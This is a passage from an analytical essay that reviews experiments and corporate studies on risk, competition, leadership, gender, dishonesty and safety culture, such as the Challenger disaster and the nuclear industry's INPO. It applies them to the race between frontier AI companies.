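In a 2008 experiment on shared danger, the biologist Manfred Milinski and colleagues gave €40 each to students in groups of six, who then had ten rounds to pay into a common fund. If the fund reached €120, the students kept whatever they had left. If it fell short, they had a 90%, 50% or 10% chance of losing the rest, depending on the group. Five of the ten groups facing a 90% risk reached the target, compared with one of ten at 50% and none at 10%.

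Risk perception seems to matter a lot here, unlike in the race game. The difference makes sense because a payment into the fund protects the person who makes it, while a racer who holds back mostly helps the rival win. But half the groups at 90% still failed, although each member would have kept €20 by paying a fair share and could expect at most €4 if the group failed. In a similar game, Scott Barrett and Astrid Dannenberg (2012) found that groups usually avoided disaster if they knew exactly how much they had to contribute, and almost always failed if the target could lie anywhere within a wide range. AI developers face the same uncertainty about the target, since nobody knows how much caution would be enough.

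Axios' *Seeing the future of AI* (2025) describes a looser game, Intelligence Rising, in which people around a table use cards and dice to act out the development of AI. A group of academics has been refining it since 2019, and Axios reports that the sessions support fears of runaway competition. Role-play like this can suggest how a race might unfold, but it's less good at showing why, because the designers write the rules and a lot changes from one session to the next.

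### Bankers and coins

If an industry's culture changes how people behave, the same person should act differently when thinking as a member of that industry. *Business culture and dishonesty in the banking industry* (Cohn, Fehr and Maréchal, Nature, 2014) tested this on 128 employees of a large international bank. The researchers asked about half of the employees seven questions about their jobs, and the rest seven questions on topics such as how much television they watched. Then everyone tossed a coin ten times in private and reported the results online. Each winning toss was worth about $20. To imitate competitive pay, the researchers paid people only if they reported at least as many wins as someone drawn at random from an earlier trial.

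Nobody could tell whether any one person had lied, but an honest group should report winning about half its tosses. The employees who had answered questions about television reported winning 51.6%, and those who had answered questions about their jobs reported winning 58.2%. If nobody hid a win, the second group must have reported about one in six of its losing tosses as wins. Cohn and colleagues estimate that 26% of that group cheated.

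The questions were assigned at random, so the result can't come from banking attracting dishonest people. Few studies in this field separate culture from selection in this way. Questions about their jobs had no significant effect on 133 employees from other industries, and questions about banks had no significant effect on 222 students.

But the other employees reported 57.8% wins overall, according to *Heterogeneity in banker culture and its influence on dishonesty* (Rahwan, Yoeli and Fasolo, 2019). Bankers who had been thinking about their work therefore cheated about as much as people in other industries did anyway. The bankers who had been thinking about television were the unusual group. So the original result suggests that this bank's culture made its staff less honest than they would otherwise have been, but not that it made them less honest than other people. Stöckl (2015) also argued,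 in *Dishonest or professional behavior?*, that the data can be interpreted differently.

Rahwan and colleagues repeated the experiment with 768 commercial bankers in two other regions:

| Bankers | Wins out of 10, after other questions | Wins out of 10, after job questions | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original bank (128 people) | 5.16 | 5.82 | 0.66 |
| Asia Pacific (620) | 5.30 | 5.40 | 0.10 |
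| Middle East (148) | 5.49 | 5.69 | 0.20 |

Neither of the new differences was statistically significant. The published averages and spreads imply a combined effect in the two new groups of about 0.12 wins in ten, with a margin of error of roughly a quarter of a win either way. That range excludes an effect as large as the original one. But the original study was small, and its range of plausible effects ran from almost zero to 1.3 wins, so the two sets of results don't necessarily contradict each other. Combining all three banks gives an estimate of about 0.2 wins, but the true effect could still be zero.

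The reminder may not have worked equally well everywhere. The researchers checked whether the job questions had made people think about banking by asking them to complete word fragments. In the Middle East, many people wrote "cooker" where the researchers hoped for "broker", and most of those who had just answered questions about their jobs wrote "clock" instead of "stock". The questions may have failed, or the check may just have suited investment bankers better than the staff of a commercial bank.

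A bigger problem is which banks took part. The Max Planck Institute for Human Development's *Bankers Are Better Than Their Reputation* says that Rahwan's team approached 27 institutions, 14 of them investment banks, and that only two commercial banks agreed. According to *Heterogeneity in banker culture and its influence on dishonesty*, many of the institutions worried about bad results. In a reply quoted by Ritter (2019) in *Maybe banking culture doesn't always make people dishonest*, the original study's investigators pointed out that the bank they studied had been involved in several prominent legal disputes, and argued that banks with a history of misconduct were less likely to have let Rahwan's team in.

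Researchers would also need a frontier AI company's permission to run the coin test there, and a company with a bad culture would have the most reason to refuse. After the first such study was publicised, companies might refuse to allow another. Dolan (2020), in *Banking culture may not necessarily have a corrosive effect on honesty*, reports Rahwan's advice that researchers with a striking new method should, where possible, repeat their work before publicising it.

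### Wall Street or Community

Varda Liberman, Steven Samuels and Lee Ross (2004), in *The Name of the Game*, had Stanford students play a repeated prisoner's dilemma for money. They called it the "Wall Street Game" for some students and the "Community Game" for others, but kept the rules and payoffs the same. In the first round, about a third of the Wall Street players cooperated, compared with about two-thirds of the Community players.

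Dormitory staff had picked out the students they thought most and least likely to cooperate, but the two groups cooperated at nearly the same rate. The staff also greatly underestimated the effect of the game's name. Liberman and colleagues found the same pattern with Israeli pilots, whose instructors made the predictions. The samples were too small to rule out an effect of character, but the name clearly mattered more than reputation.

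In *Social Framing Effects* (2012), Tore Ellingsen, Magnus Johannesson and colleagues tested the same idea in Sweden, calling the game either the "Community Game" or the "Stock Market Game". The community name again produced more cooperation, but the difference disappeared when the players moved one after the other or when only one player had a choice. Ellingsen and colleagues concluded that the name changes what people expect the other player to do. If the word "community" simply made people kinder, it should have increased cooperation in those versions too.

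This is some evidence for the idea from Fudenberg and Koh's model that a culture could cause a race by teaching founders to expect betrayal. If so, the culture should matter less when leaders can see each other's decisions before making their own, which outside inspection of the companies might allow.

### Who chooses to compete

In the experiments described so far, the experimenters decided who played, but founders choose to start companies. Experiments in which people choose whether to take part show how an industry could fill up with competitive and overconfident people, even if they share no beliefs about technology.

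In *Do Women Shy Away from Competition? Do Men Compete Too Much?* (2007), Muriel Niederle and Lise Vesterlund put 80 people into groups of two men and two women and gave them five minutes to add up sets of two-digit numbers. They first paid everyone 50 cents for each correct answer. Then they held a tournament in which the best of the four earned $2 per correct answer and the others got nothing. Men and women did about equally well under both payment schemes. For the next round, each person could choose which scheme to be paid under.

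The tournament paid its winner four times as much, so entering raised expected earnings for anyone with more than a one in four chance of winning. Among the men, 73% entered, compared with 35% of the women. Judged by expected earnings, too many low-performing men entered and too few high-performing women did. Confidence was part of the reason, as 75% of the men and 43% of the women thought they had been the best in their group of four, though only a quarter could have been.

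Suppose that a field is 22% women, like the AI workforce in Interface's estimate, and that its leaders are the people who choose to enter a contest like this one. Women would then make up 12% of the leaders. If those leaders chose afresh whether to enter a second contest, at the same rates, the share would fall to 6%, close to the 7% of founding places that women hold at the seven AI companies. In practice the second contest would have less effect, because people who had chosen to compete once would probably do so again.

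Many later experiments have found a similar gap between men and women, but researchers disagree about its cause. Niederle and Vesterlund attributed part of it to a taste for competition itself. Ben Gillen, Erik Snowberg and Leeat Yariv (2019) showed that measuring risk attitudes or confidence with a single question is so imprecise that some of their effect is mistaken for a taste for competition. When they measured both more carefully, differences in risk attitudes and confidence accounted for the whole gap.

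The gap isn't universal either. Uri Gneezy, Kenneth Leonard and John List (2009) offered a similar choice to people throwing tennis balls into a bucket. Among the Maasai of Tanzania, a patriarchal society, 50% of men and 26% of women chose to compete. Among the Khasi of north-east India, who trace descent and pass on property through women, 39% of men and 54% of women did. We can't identify which custom made the difference by comparing only two societies, but the reversal would be hard to explain by biology alone.

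Colin Camerer and Dan Lovallo (1999), in *Overconfidence and Excess Entry*, studied a different mistake. Their players decided, without talking, whether to enter a market with room for a set number of firms. The top-ranked entrants filled those places and shared $50, while each of the other entrants lost $10. With room for four firms, the gains and losses cancel out if nine players enter, and the group loses money if a tenth joins them.

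In some rounds the ranks were random, and in others they depended on skill at puzzles or trivia. More people entered when skill mattered, because they overrated their chances. The effect was much stronger when people had been told in the invitation that skill would count, which attracted those who thought they were good. Many of them correctly expected the average entrant to lose money and entered anyway. They seem to have forgotten that their rivals had volunteered for the same reason, a mistake Camerer and Lovallo call "reference group neglect".

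A founder who starts an AI company because she expects to be more careful than her competitors could easily make this mistake. Her competitors may have started theirs for the same reason. Each would then feel what Tan calls the saviour premium, and the more sincerely they believed in their own caution, the more of them would join the race.

People also underrate themselves at some tasks. Don Moore and Daylian Cain (2007) found that players entered contests too often when the task was easy and too seldom when it was hard, apparently because they noticed their own difficulties and forgot that others had them too. Building a frontier model is hard, so most engineers may underestimate their chances. The few who still enter would have to be unusually confident, able or well funded.

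### Do women take fewer risks in the laboratory?

For a long time economists treated it as settled that men take more risks than women. *Gender Differences in Preferences* (2009), a review of the experiments by Rachel Croson and Uri Gneezy, concluded that women are on average more risk-averse than men, though it found little or no such difference among managers and professionals. In *Strong Evidence for Gender Differences in Risk Taking* (2012), Gary Charness and Gneezy collected fifteen sets of experiments that all used a simple game in which each player gets some money and decides how much of it to stake on a favourable gamble. The women consistently staked less than the men.

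In *Are Women Really More Risk-Averse than Men?* (2015), Julie Nelson re-examined the published studies and found that the gaps between men and women were usually less than half a standard deviation. Even at half a standard deviation, the bell curves for men and women overlap by 80%. She also argued that economists had emphasised results that fitted the stereotype and played down those that didn't.

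Antonio Filippin and Paolo Crosetto (2016), in *A Reconsideration of Gender Differences in Risk Attitudes*, found that whether men and women differ in risk-taking depends on the task. They gathered data on about 7,000 people from 54 experiments that had used the same test, designed by Charles Holt and Susan Laury. Participants make ten choices between a safer lottery, which pays $2.00 or $1.60, and a riskier one, which pays $3.85 or $0.10. The chance of the higher prize rises from 10% in the first choice to 100% in the last. Fewer than one in ten of the experiments had found a significant difference between men and women. The combined data showed a significant but small difference, about a sixth of a standard deviation.

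The tests that show larger gaps between men and women tend to offer a completely safe option and fixed probabilities. Two examples are Charness and Gneezy's game, in which a player can keep all the money, and the survey by Borwein and colleagues, which offered a choice between a certain $1,000 and a gamble. Women may like certainty more than men do without being much more cautious when every option is risky.

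The heads of AI companies say they don't have a safe option, since a rival would build the system anyway. If Filippin and Crosetto are right, men and women should differ least in this kind of choice, so replacing male leaders with female ones would have little effect on the race. It might have more effect on decisions where a safe option does exist, such as whether to cancel a product.

### Norms, payoffs and the size of the stakes

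The experiments measure different things, so their results are only roughly comparable, but some of the differences are large enough to be informative.

| What differed | What people did | Difference, in percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| Sex | Entered the tournament | 38 |
| Name of the game | Cooperated in the first round | About 33 |
| Rival's last move in the race game | Chose Unsafe | 7 to 20, depending on the analysis |
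| Maximum risk in the race game, 10% or 90% | Chose Unsafe | 8 |
| Job questions, original bank | Reported a winning toss | 6.6 |
| Job questions, two later banks | Reported a winning toss | 1.2 |
| Sex | Chose Unsafe in the race game | 3, possibly zero |

Personal traits seem to affect who enters a contest more than how people act once they are in it. At that point, their expectations about the other player matter more than their traits. This fits the selection explanation quite well, and it also fits a version of the cultural explanation in which culture mainly shapes what people expect from rivals. It gives little support to the idea that men in these positions race because they are men.

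Changing a game's name changed how people played even though the payoffs stayed the same, so incentives can't be the whole explanation. But this doesn't show that norms are stronger than payoffs in general, because the prisoner's dilemmas were played for small sums and no player risked losing a company.

People don't necessarily behave differently when more money is at stake. On the British television show *Golden Balls*, two contestants each chose whether to split a jackpot or try to steal it. The jackpots averaged more than $20,000, and Martijn van den Assem, Dennie van Dolder and Richard Thaler (2012) found that contestants still chose to split 53% of the time. Guillaume Fréchette reviewed thirteen experiments that had tested both students and professionals, and in most of them the two groups behaved in broadly similar ways.

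Company decisions also differ from these games because groups usually make them. A review by Tim Wildschut and colleagues (2003) found that groups compete more than individuals do in games like the prisoner's dilemma. Executives also risk other people's money and safety. In a large Danish experiment by Ola Andersson, Håkan Holm and colleagues (2016), people took the same risks for others as for themselves when nobody could lose money, but took more risk for others when losses were possible. Both findings suggest that a company might behave more recklessly than its chief executive would alone.

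Some of the results may also be wrong. When the Open Science Collaboration (2015) repeated about a hundred psychology experiments, it got a significant result in the same direction for only 36% of them. A similar project in experimental economics, led by Camerer, did so for 61%, but it covered only eighteen experiments. A wider effort published in 2026 succeeded with about half of the claims it tested, according to Replication Index. The gap in tournament entry and the effect of a game's name have both held up in repeat experiments. The effect of reminding bankers about their jobs has not so far, and nobody else appears to have repeated the AI race game with human players.

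Another limitation of the race game is that its players were anonymous and could communicate only through their moves, whereas the heads of the AI companies know each other and can talk directly. David Balliet (2010) reviewed experiments in which people could talk before deciding whether to cooperate, and found that talking increased cooperation a great deal, especially face to face. But company leaders would have to keep any agreement to cooperate for years, within the limits of competition law, and would have far more to gain from breaking it than the participants in those experiments did.

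## Evidence from other industries: chief executives, boards and accidents

Companies often replace their chief executives, so there are thousands of cases of a new person running much the same business. Investigators have also reconstructed a few famous accidents almost meeting by meeting. None of this evidence is about AI, but it comes from real decisions with much higher stakes than a laboratory game.

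### Does it matter who runs a company?

When a company starts buying its rivals soon after hiring a new boss, the boss may have a taste for takeovers, or the time may have been right for them. Bertrand and Schoar (2003), in *Managing with Style*, tried to separate these explanations by following managers from one employer to the next. They tracked just over 500 senior managers who had each spent at least three years at two or more large American companies between 1969 and 1999. For each company, they estimated, for example, how much debt it would normally carry given its history, its finances and the year. Then they checked whether the difference between the actual and expected amounts followed the manager.

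| Decision | Variation explained without knowing the managers | Variation explained with the managers known | Share of a manager's habit that reappears at the next company | The same, before the manager arrives |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Number of acquisitions | 25% | 36% | 49% | −2% |
| Research spending | 78% | 83% | 65% | 9% |
| Debt | 39% | 41% | 40% | 2% |
| Dividends | 65% | 72% | 80% | 6% |
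| Capital spending | 91% | 96% | 5% | 1% |

If a manager's first company made one more acquisition a year than expected, the second would typically make about half an acquisition a year more than expected. For the last column, Bertrand and Schoar pretended that each manager had joined the second company three years early. Almost none of the difference carried over, so the changes at the second company seem to have come after the manager arrived.

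The differences between managers were large. The average company made 0.7 acquisitions a year. A manager at the 25th percentile made about 0.5 fewer a year than expected, and one at the 75th percentile made about 0.4 more. Managers with MBAs tended to be more aggressive, and those from older generations more conservative. *The Effect of Managers on Systematic Risk* (Schoar, Yeung and Zuo, 2020) later used the same approach to show that managers also help explain how exposed a company is to swings in the whole market.

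The capital-spending row is odd, however, because knowing the managers improves the prediction by five points, even though almost none of a manager's spending habit carries over to the next company.

Bertrand and Schoar didn't claim to have proved causation, because companies don't pick managers at random. A board that has decided to expand will look for somebody who likes expanding. Fee, Hadlock and Pierce (2013), in *Managers with and without Style*, therefore studied chief executives who left for reasons unconnected with strategy, such as death or illness. Company policy changed no more than usual after these departures, although it should have changed more if chief executives impose their own tastes. The researchers' summary of an early version, *Managers Who Lack Style*, posted by Small (2011), covers 8,615 companies and reports no significant abnormal change in growth, investment, debt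 or profitability.

Policies did change abnormally after other departures, and they changed more when the company probably had a deeper pool of candidates. Fee and colleagues conclude that managers have styles, but that boards know a manager's style when they hire. The researchers also found that managers don't carry their styles between employers, and argued that the standard statistical test for style is unsuitable.

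On this account, the board decides on the change and the new manager carries it out. That would support the view that replacing the head of an AI company makes little difference as long as the same people choose the successor. But the account applies poorly to founders with voting control, such as Zuckerberg, whom no board chose to carry out a strategy it already had in mind.

Clean evidence is scarce because few chief executives die suddenly, and a long illness gives the board time to plan. *Good and Bad CEOs* (2026) identifies 449 who died while running listed American companies between 1980 and 2012, and only 152 of those deaths were sudden.

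In *Do CEOs Matter?*, Bennedsen, Pérez-González and Wolfenzon (2020) studied companies whose chief executives went into hospital. This avoids the question of who chooses the successor, because the company keeps the same boss but loses that person's attention for a while. According to INSEAD's summary (2020), the data covered nearly 13,000 small and medium-sized Danish companies, and a stay of five to seven days cut profitability by 7% that year. The illness of other senior executives had no similar effect. The effects were larger in family-controlled companies, and also in growing companies and industries that depend heavily on skilled people, as young AI companies typically do. However, a company can suffer when its boss is absent even if any other competent boss would have made the same decisions.

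Evidence from governments suggests that leaders affect outcomes more when they have more power. Benjamin Jones and Benjamin Olken (2005) examined 57 national leaders who died in office from natural causes or accidents. They found that economic growth tended to change after autocrats died, but found no such effect for democratic leaders. A founder with most of the shareholder votes is more like the autocrats than a hired chief executive is.

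Dessein and Santos's *Managerial Style and Attention*, a theoretical paper, models managers who have limited attention and concentrate on what they already know best. In the model, this does little harm in a simple business, but in a complex one, small differences in managers' expertise can lead to very different companies. If that is right, an AI lab run by a safety researcher could end up very different from one run by a salesman, even with the same investors.

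### Overconfident chief executives

Economists study what sitting chief executives do with their own money because they can't easily give them personality tests. A stock option lets an executive buy shares in the company at a fixed price, typically at any time between the fourth and tenth year after receiving it. Because the executive's job and reputation already depend on the company, a cautious person would use a valuable option early, sell the shares and invest the money elsewhere.

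In *Behavioral CEOs*, Malmendier and Tate (2015) count a chief executive as overconfident if he keeps a stock option into its final year although it was already well worth exercising, for example an option to buy shares at $100 when they trade at $140.

*Who Makes Acquisitions?* (Malmendier and Tate, 2007) applied the overconfidence measure to chief executives of 394 large American companies from 1980 to 1994. The odds of making an acquisition were 65% higher under an overconfident chief executive. If a company had a 10% chance of making an acquisition in a given year under an ordinary chief executive, it would have about a 15% chance under an overconfident one. Investors also liked the overconfident executives' deals less. In the three days around the announcement, the buyer's shares fell by an average of 0.90% under overconfident chief executives and 0.12% under others. For a company worth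 $10 billion, that is a loss of $90 million instead of $12 million.

The problem seems to lie mostly in how these chief executives perceive risk. Malmendier and Tate considered two other explanations: that the executives enjoyed risk, or that they knew something good about the company that investors didn't. Inside knowledge should have made the options pay off, but the executives typically lost money by holding them. People who enjoy risk shouldn't have favoured paying in cash or buying companies in unrelated industries, as this group did. These executives also differ from bosses who build empires at the shareholders' expense, because they are betting their own money as well.

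The measure has problems. It classified about 20% of chief executives as overconfident in the early data and about 40% later, after companies had begun granting far more options in a rising market. Results from two databases that should match have a correlation of only 0.56. Bayat rejects the measure in *Does CEOs' Holding of Vested Options Measure Overconfidence?*, arguing that the decision to hold options depends considerably on company and market conditions.

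*What Is CEO Overconfidence?* (Kaplan, Sorensen and Zakolyukina, 2020) tested a measure that classes chief executives as overconfident if they hold their stock options too long. It compared the measure with assessments based on four-hour interviews, most of which took place before the person became a chief executive. Those who later held their options too long had scored lower on listening, openness to criticism and keeping commitments, which supports the measure. But only 67 people in the sample became heads of public companies, and nine of them held their options too long.

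Overconfident chief executives spend freely when their companies have plenty of cash, but may turn down even good projects if they have to raise money from outsiders. They think their company's shares are worth more than the market price, so selling new ones feels like giving money away. Malmendier and Tate (2004), in *CEO Overconfidence and Corporate Investment*, found that investment followed cash flow more closely under overconfident chief executives. When they repeated the test on data from 1997 to 2012, they found the pattern only in companies with a poor credit rating or no rating.

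This restraint probably works badly in AI. It depends on investors being less optimistic than the founder, and the founders of the leading companies have had little trouble finding investors who share their optimism and accept enormous valuations.

Overconfidence also has benefits, which may be why boards keep appointing people who have it. *CEO Overconfidence and Innovation* (Galasso and Simcoe, 2010) studied 290 large companies and 627 chief executives. The arrival of an overconfident chief executive was associated with a 25 to 35% rise in patents, weighted by how often later patents cited them. The increase was larger in competitive industries and when the chief executive was also chairman and president. Patenting showed no unusual trend before the new chief executive arrived, which makes it less likely that boards were simply hiring optimists for companies that were already about to invent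 more.

Several AI companies meet both conditions, since they face fierce competition and one person holds a lot of power in each. This makes it plausible that, as critics say, a founder's self-belief drives the technology forward. But patents measure only new ideas, and a company can file many of them without risking other people's safety.

Boards can affect how much a company gains from an overconfident chief executive. Kraft, Dickler and Withers (2023) found in *When Do Firms Benefit from Overconfident CEOs?* that overconfident chief executives produced the most breakthrough inventions under boards with both expertise and power. Powerful boards without expertise did worse than boards with neither. This is a reason for AI companies to have directors who understand the technology, though the study didn't measure whether such directors also prevent accidents.

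Boards also remove some chief executives at either extreme of optimism. Campbell and colleagues, whose work Malmendier and Tate review, found that chief executives with very low or very high optimism were more likely to lose their jobs than moderately optimistic ones. Founder control weakens this correction, because an overconfident founder may stay until he changes his own mind.

### Companies run by their founders

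*Founder-CEOs, Investment Decisions, and Stock Market Performance* (Fahlenbrach, 2009) found that founders ran about 11% of the largest listed American companies. The founder-run companies spent more on research and equipment than the others. A strategy of investing in them from 1993 to 2002 would have beaten a standard benchmark by about 8% a year.

Founders also seem to be more confident than hired chief executives. Joon Mahn Lee, Byoung-Hyoun Hwang and Hailiang Chen (2017) found that founders used more optimistic language, issued earnings forecasts that were more often too high, and held their stock options for longer.

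The good returns may partly reflect survivorship bias. A sample of large companies leaves out many of the failures, because a founder who bets the company and loses rarely gets to run one of America's largest firms.

Renée Adams, Heitor Almeida and Daniel Ferreira (2005), in *Powerful CEOs and Their Impact on Corporate Performance*, studied how much company performance varies rather than how good it is on average. They counted a chief executive as more powerful if he was a founder, held several top titles or was the only executive on the board. Share returns varied more in companies with powerful chief executives. This makes sense because committees tend to water down both brilliant ideas and terrible ones. The finding suggests that founder control widens the range of outcomes for AI, so a company run by a careful founder could be much safer than a normal company, and one run by a careless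 founder much less safe.

### Do women at the top take fewer risks?

In 2010 Christine Lagarde, then France's finance minister, suggested that the financial crisis would have looked quite different if the failed bank Lehman Brothers had been "Lehman Sisters". The usual reasoning is that women are more cautious than men, so a company with more women at the top will be more cautious too. Surveys and experiments show that women are more cautious on average, but the gap is modest and depends on how researchers measure it. The reasoning also assumes that women who reach the top resemble women in general.

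Adams and Patricia Funk (2012) tested that assumption in *Beyond the Glass Ceiling*, a survey of the directors and chief executives of Sweden's listed companies. Like women in the general population, the female directors cared more than the men about other people's welfare and less about power. But unlike women in general, they cared less than the men about tradition and security, and they were slightly more willing to take risks. The most likely explanation is selection, since women who prized security might have left the path to the boardroom early on, especially when that path was harder for them than for their male colleagues.

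In *Executive Board Composition and Bank Risk Taking*, Allen Berger, Thomas Kick and Klaus Schaeck (2014) studied behaviour instead of attitudes. They followed the executive teams of German banks from 1994 to 2010 and used compulsory retirements to identify changes that banks hadn't made for strategic reasons. When the share of women rose, banks' business became somewhat riskier. Younger teams also took more risk, while teams with more PhDs took less. One explanation for the result on women is that the new female executives had less experience than the men. If so, the effect might disappear as they gained more. Compulsory retirement also determines only when a post falls vacant, and the bank still chooses who fills it.

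Adams and Vanitha Ragunathan (2017) tested Lagarde's suggestion in *Lehman Sisters*. They found that listed banks with more women on their boards did not take fewer risks around the time of the crisis, and were no less risky than other banks. Vathunyoo Sila, Angelica Gonzalez and Jens Hagendorff (2016) likewise found no effect of women directors on the riskiness of American companies' shares.

Some studies do find more caution at companies with women in senior roles, particularly when a woman has the top job rather than one of many board seats. Mara Faccio, Maria-Teresa Marchica and Roberto Mura (2016) found that European companies run by women had less debt and steadier profits and were more likely to survive. Jiekun Huang and Darren Kisgen (2013) found that American companies with female chief executives or finance chiefs made fewer acquisitions, and that investors reacted better to the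 ones they made. The women also exercised their stock options earlier, so they were less overconfident on Malmendier and Tate's measure.

The objection that Fee and colleagues raised against Bertrand and Schoar also applies to these findings. A company that has already decided to be careful may be more willing to appoint a woman, or a cautious woman may prefer to join a careful company.

A law that forces companies to appoint women gets around part of this problem. In 2003 Norway passed a law requiring at least 40% of each sex on the boards of public limited companies, and eventually gave them until 2008 to comply or face dissolution. Women had held about 9% of the seats. *The Changing of the Boards* (Kenneth Ahern and Amy Dittmar, 2012) compared companies that had to change their boards a lot with those that had to change them less. When the government announced the plan in 2002, shares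 in companies with no women directors fell by about 3.5% relative to their industry, while shares in the other companies hardly moved. In the following years, the companies that had to appoint more women took on more debt, made more acquisitions and performed worse. Their new directors were younger and had less experience.

Espen Eckbo, Knut Nygaard and Karin Thorburn (2022) dispute that the companies were harmed. The share prices all moved on the same few days, when other news could have affected every company, so a hundred companies falling together aren't a hundred independent pieces of evidence. When Eckbo and colleagues allowed for this, they could no longer distinguish the effect on share prices from zero. They also found no reliable decline in later performance.

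Even if Eckbo and colleagues are right, the quota does not support the idea that women make companies cautious, and it is only a weak test of that idea because it changed boards and not chief executives. Marianne Bertrand, Sandra Black and colleagues (2019) found little sign that the quota helped women elsewhere in the companies. It did seem to affect how companies treated their staff. David Matsa and Amalia Miller (2013) found that the Norwegian companies laid off fewer workers than similar ones in neighbouring countries, which raised labour costs and reduced short-term profits.

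Women on boards may well change a company's priorities, but the evidence that they lead it to take fewer risks is weak. The evidence is somewhat stronger for women chief executives, who have more power over decisions. No study has examined a woman who founded and controlled a company at the frontier of a dangerous technology.

### How NASA got used to a fault

On 28 January 1986, the space shuttle Challenger broke apart 73 seconds after launch, killing its crew of seven. Two rubber O-rings had failed to seal a joint in one of its booster rockets, and hot gas leaked through. Engineers had known for years that the joint was faulty. The sociologist Diane Vaughan spent years studying the records and, in *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996), rejected the explanation that reckless managers had ignored the engineers to keep to the schedule, which was roughly what she had assumed at first.

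The problem first appeared in a 1977 test, when the joint opened slightly under pressure although its designers had expected it to close. Engineers at NASA and Morton Thiokol, the company that built the boosters, disagreed about how much this mattered but concluded that the rings would still seal. After the shuttle's second flight, in 1981, they found that hot gas had eaten into one of the rings. They measured the damage, ran tests and calculated that a ring could lose much more rubber and still work. The joint also had a second ring behind the first.

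From then on, damage of that size counted as expected. When worse damage appeared, the engineers repeated the process and raised the limit. In 1985 a ring in one joint failed completely and the gas reached the backup ring. NASA responded by placing a formal constraint on launches, then waived it for one flight after another.

Vaughan calls this the "normalization of deviance", in which a group finds something that breaks its own standards, studies it, decides it is tolerable and carries on. The next problem then looks small compared with the last one the group accepted. At each step the engineers followed the rules and reported to their superiors, and nobody had to hide anything or be unusually willing to take risks.

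The evening before the launch, with below-freezing temperatures forecast, Thiokol's engineers advised NASA not to launch below 53°F, the temperature of the coldest previous launch, because cold rubber stiffens and seals more slowly. But their evidence looked inconsistent because damage had also occurred on one warm day. They had compared only the flights with damaged rings. If they had included the others, they would have seen that all four launches at 63°F or below had caused damage, compared with three out of twenty at 66°F or above. After NASA's managers challenged the argument, Thiokol's managers asked for a private discussion, overruled their engineers and approved the launch.

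The presidential commission that investigated the accident put more weight on incentives than Vaughan does. It concluded that Thiokol's managers changed their minds at NASA's urging, against their engineers' views, "to accommodate a major customer". NASA had promised Congress cheap and frequent flights and planned 15 for that year.

In Vaughan's account, the pressure to keep flying had helped shape NASA's culture years earlier, so the people in the meeting experienced it as ordinary good engineering. NASA customarily required numbers before anyone could stop a launch, and the engineers had only a worry and some photographs of soot. In a different culture, they might have had to prove that the launch was safe.

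Most of the people in charge at NASA during the Challenger disaster had left by 2003. Foam insulation had been breaking off the shuttle's fuel tank and hitting the craft for years, and NASA had come to treat this as a maintenance problem. In January 2003 a piece damaged the wing of the shuttle Columbia, which broke up on its return to Earth, killing all seven people on board. The investigators, with Vaughan's help, found many of the same habits that had preceded Challenger. This is only one case, but it is some of the best evidence that an organisation can repeat a mistake under new leaders when neither its culture nor its incentives have really changed.

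### Nuclear operators after Three Mile Island

In March 1979 a valve stuck open at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania. The operators misread their instruments, and part of the reactor's core melted. A similar valve had stuck open at another American plant 18 months earlier, but the operators at Three Mile Island hadn't heard what was learned from it.

Very little radiation escaped, but the companies that owned reactors realised that the public and the government would judge them all by the worst among them. They already shared some of the financial risk, because American law requires every operator to help pay if an accident at any plant causes more damage than that plant's insurance covers. Before the end of the year they set up the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO). Joseph Rees tells its history in *Hostages of Each Other* (1994).

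INPO sends a team of inspectors to each plant every couple of years. Some of them work at other companies' plants, so they know what good practice looks like and where people hide problems. They spend about two weeks watching the staff at work and then grade the plant. INPO keeps its reports confidential, which encourages staff to speak openly. But once a year it gathers the chief executives and shows them how each plant did. According to Rees, few things moved a chief executive as much as doing badly in front of his peers.

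Embarrassment wasn't always enough. INPO criticised the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania for years without much result. In 1987 the government's Nuclear Regulatory Commission shut the plant down after learning that operators had been sleeping on duty. INPO then sent the owner a damning assessment of its management, and the company's two top executives soon left. The nuclear companies' insurer also takes INPO's grades into account. A company that ignored INPO therefore risked closure of its plant by the regulator and higher insurance charges, and its boss risked dismissal by the board.

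The average American reactor had about seven unplanned automatic shutdowns a year in 1980 and about one by the early 1990s. INPO was not the only cause of this improvement, since the regulator also became much stricter and operators gained experience. The system also did not catch everything. In 2002 workers at Davis-Besse in Ohio found that acid had eaten through the thick steel of the reactor's lid, leaving only a thin inner lining to hold back the pressure. The company had put off an inspection to keep the plant running.

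The chemical industry tried something similar without the sanctions. After a gas leak in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people in 1984, chemical companies drew up a code of conduct called Responsible Care. At first, nobody checked whether members followed the code, and nobody expelled those that didn't. Andrew King and Michael Lenox (2000) found that American members reduced their pollution more slowly than companies outside the scheme. Both industries faced a shared threat to their reputation, but only the nuclear operators gave somebody the power to check and punish them.

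It also helped that the nuclear operators weren't really competing. In the 1980s most were local monopolies, so a company in Ohio lost nothing by teaching one in Georgia how to run a reactor. Many states later opened their electricity markets, and about half of the country's reactors passed to companies that sold power at market prices. Catherine Hausman (2014) found that safety didn't get worse at these plants, and on some measures it improved. A reactor earns nothing while shut down, so the owners had a good commercial reason to avoid the small failures that stop it.

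### What carries over to AI companies

The studies of chief executives probably understate how much individual leaders matter in AI. Most of them cover large, established companies with hired chief executives, and one person seems to have more influence in young companies, complex businesses and companies where nobody can overrule the boss. The findings on overconfidence also apply to AI fairly well, at least in direction. Boards and investors select optimists, who invent more but also make expensive mistakes they didn't foresee.

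We can't use the cost of those mistakes, such as a 0.9% fall in a share price, to estimate the chance of an AI catastrophe. When an overconfident chief executive overpays for a rival, the company's shareholders lose money and the share price falls within days. An AI company that underestimates a danger may get no such signal, and much of the loss would fall on people outside the company.

Studies of women on boards give little reason to expect that appointing more women directors would slow the AI race. The effect of having more women founders is less certain, because studies of female chief executives are more encouraging and none covers a comparable case.

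The Challenger case most closely resembles the daily work of an AI lab. Staff find a model doing something it shouldn't, explain it, judge it tolerable and release the model, and the next odd result looks less alarming. This could happen even in a company full of careful people. AI developers may be more vulnerable to it than NASA's engineers were, because there is no agreed way to measure an AI model's safety margin, whereas the engineers could remove the O-rings after a flight and measure how much rubber was left.

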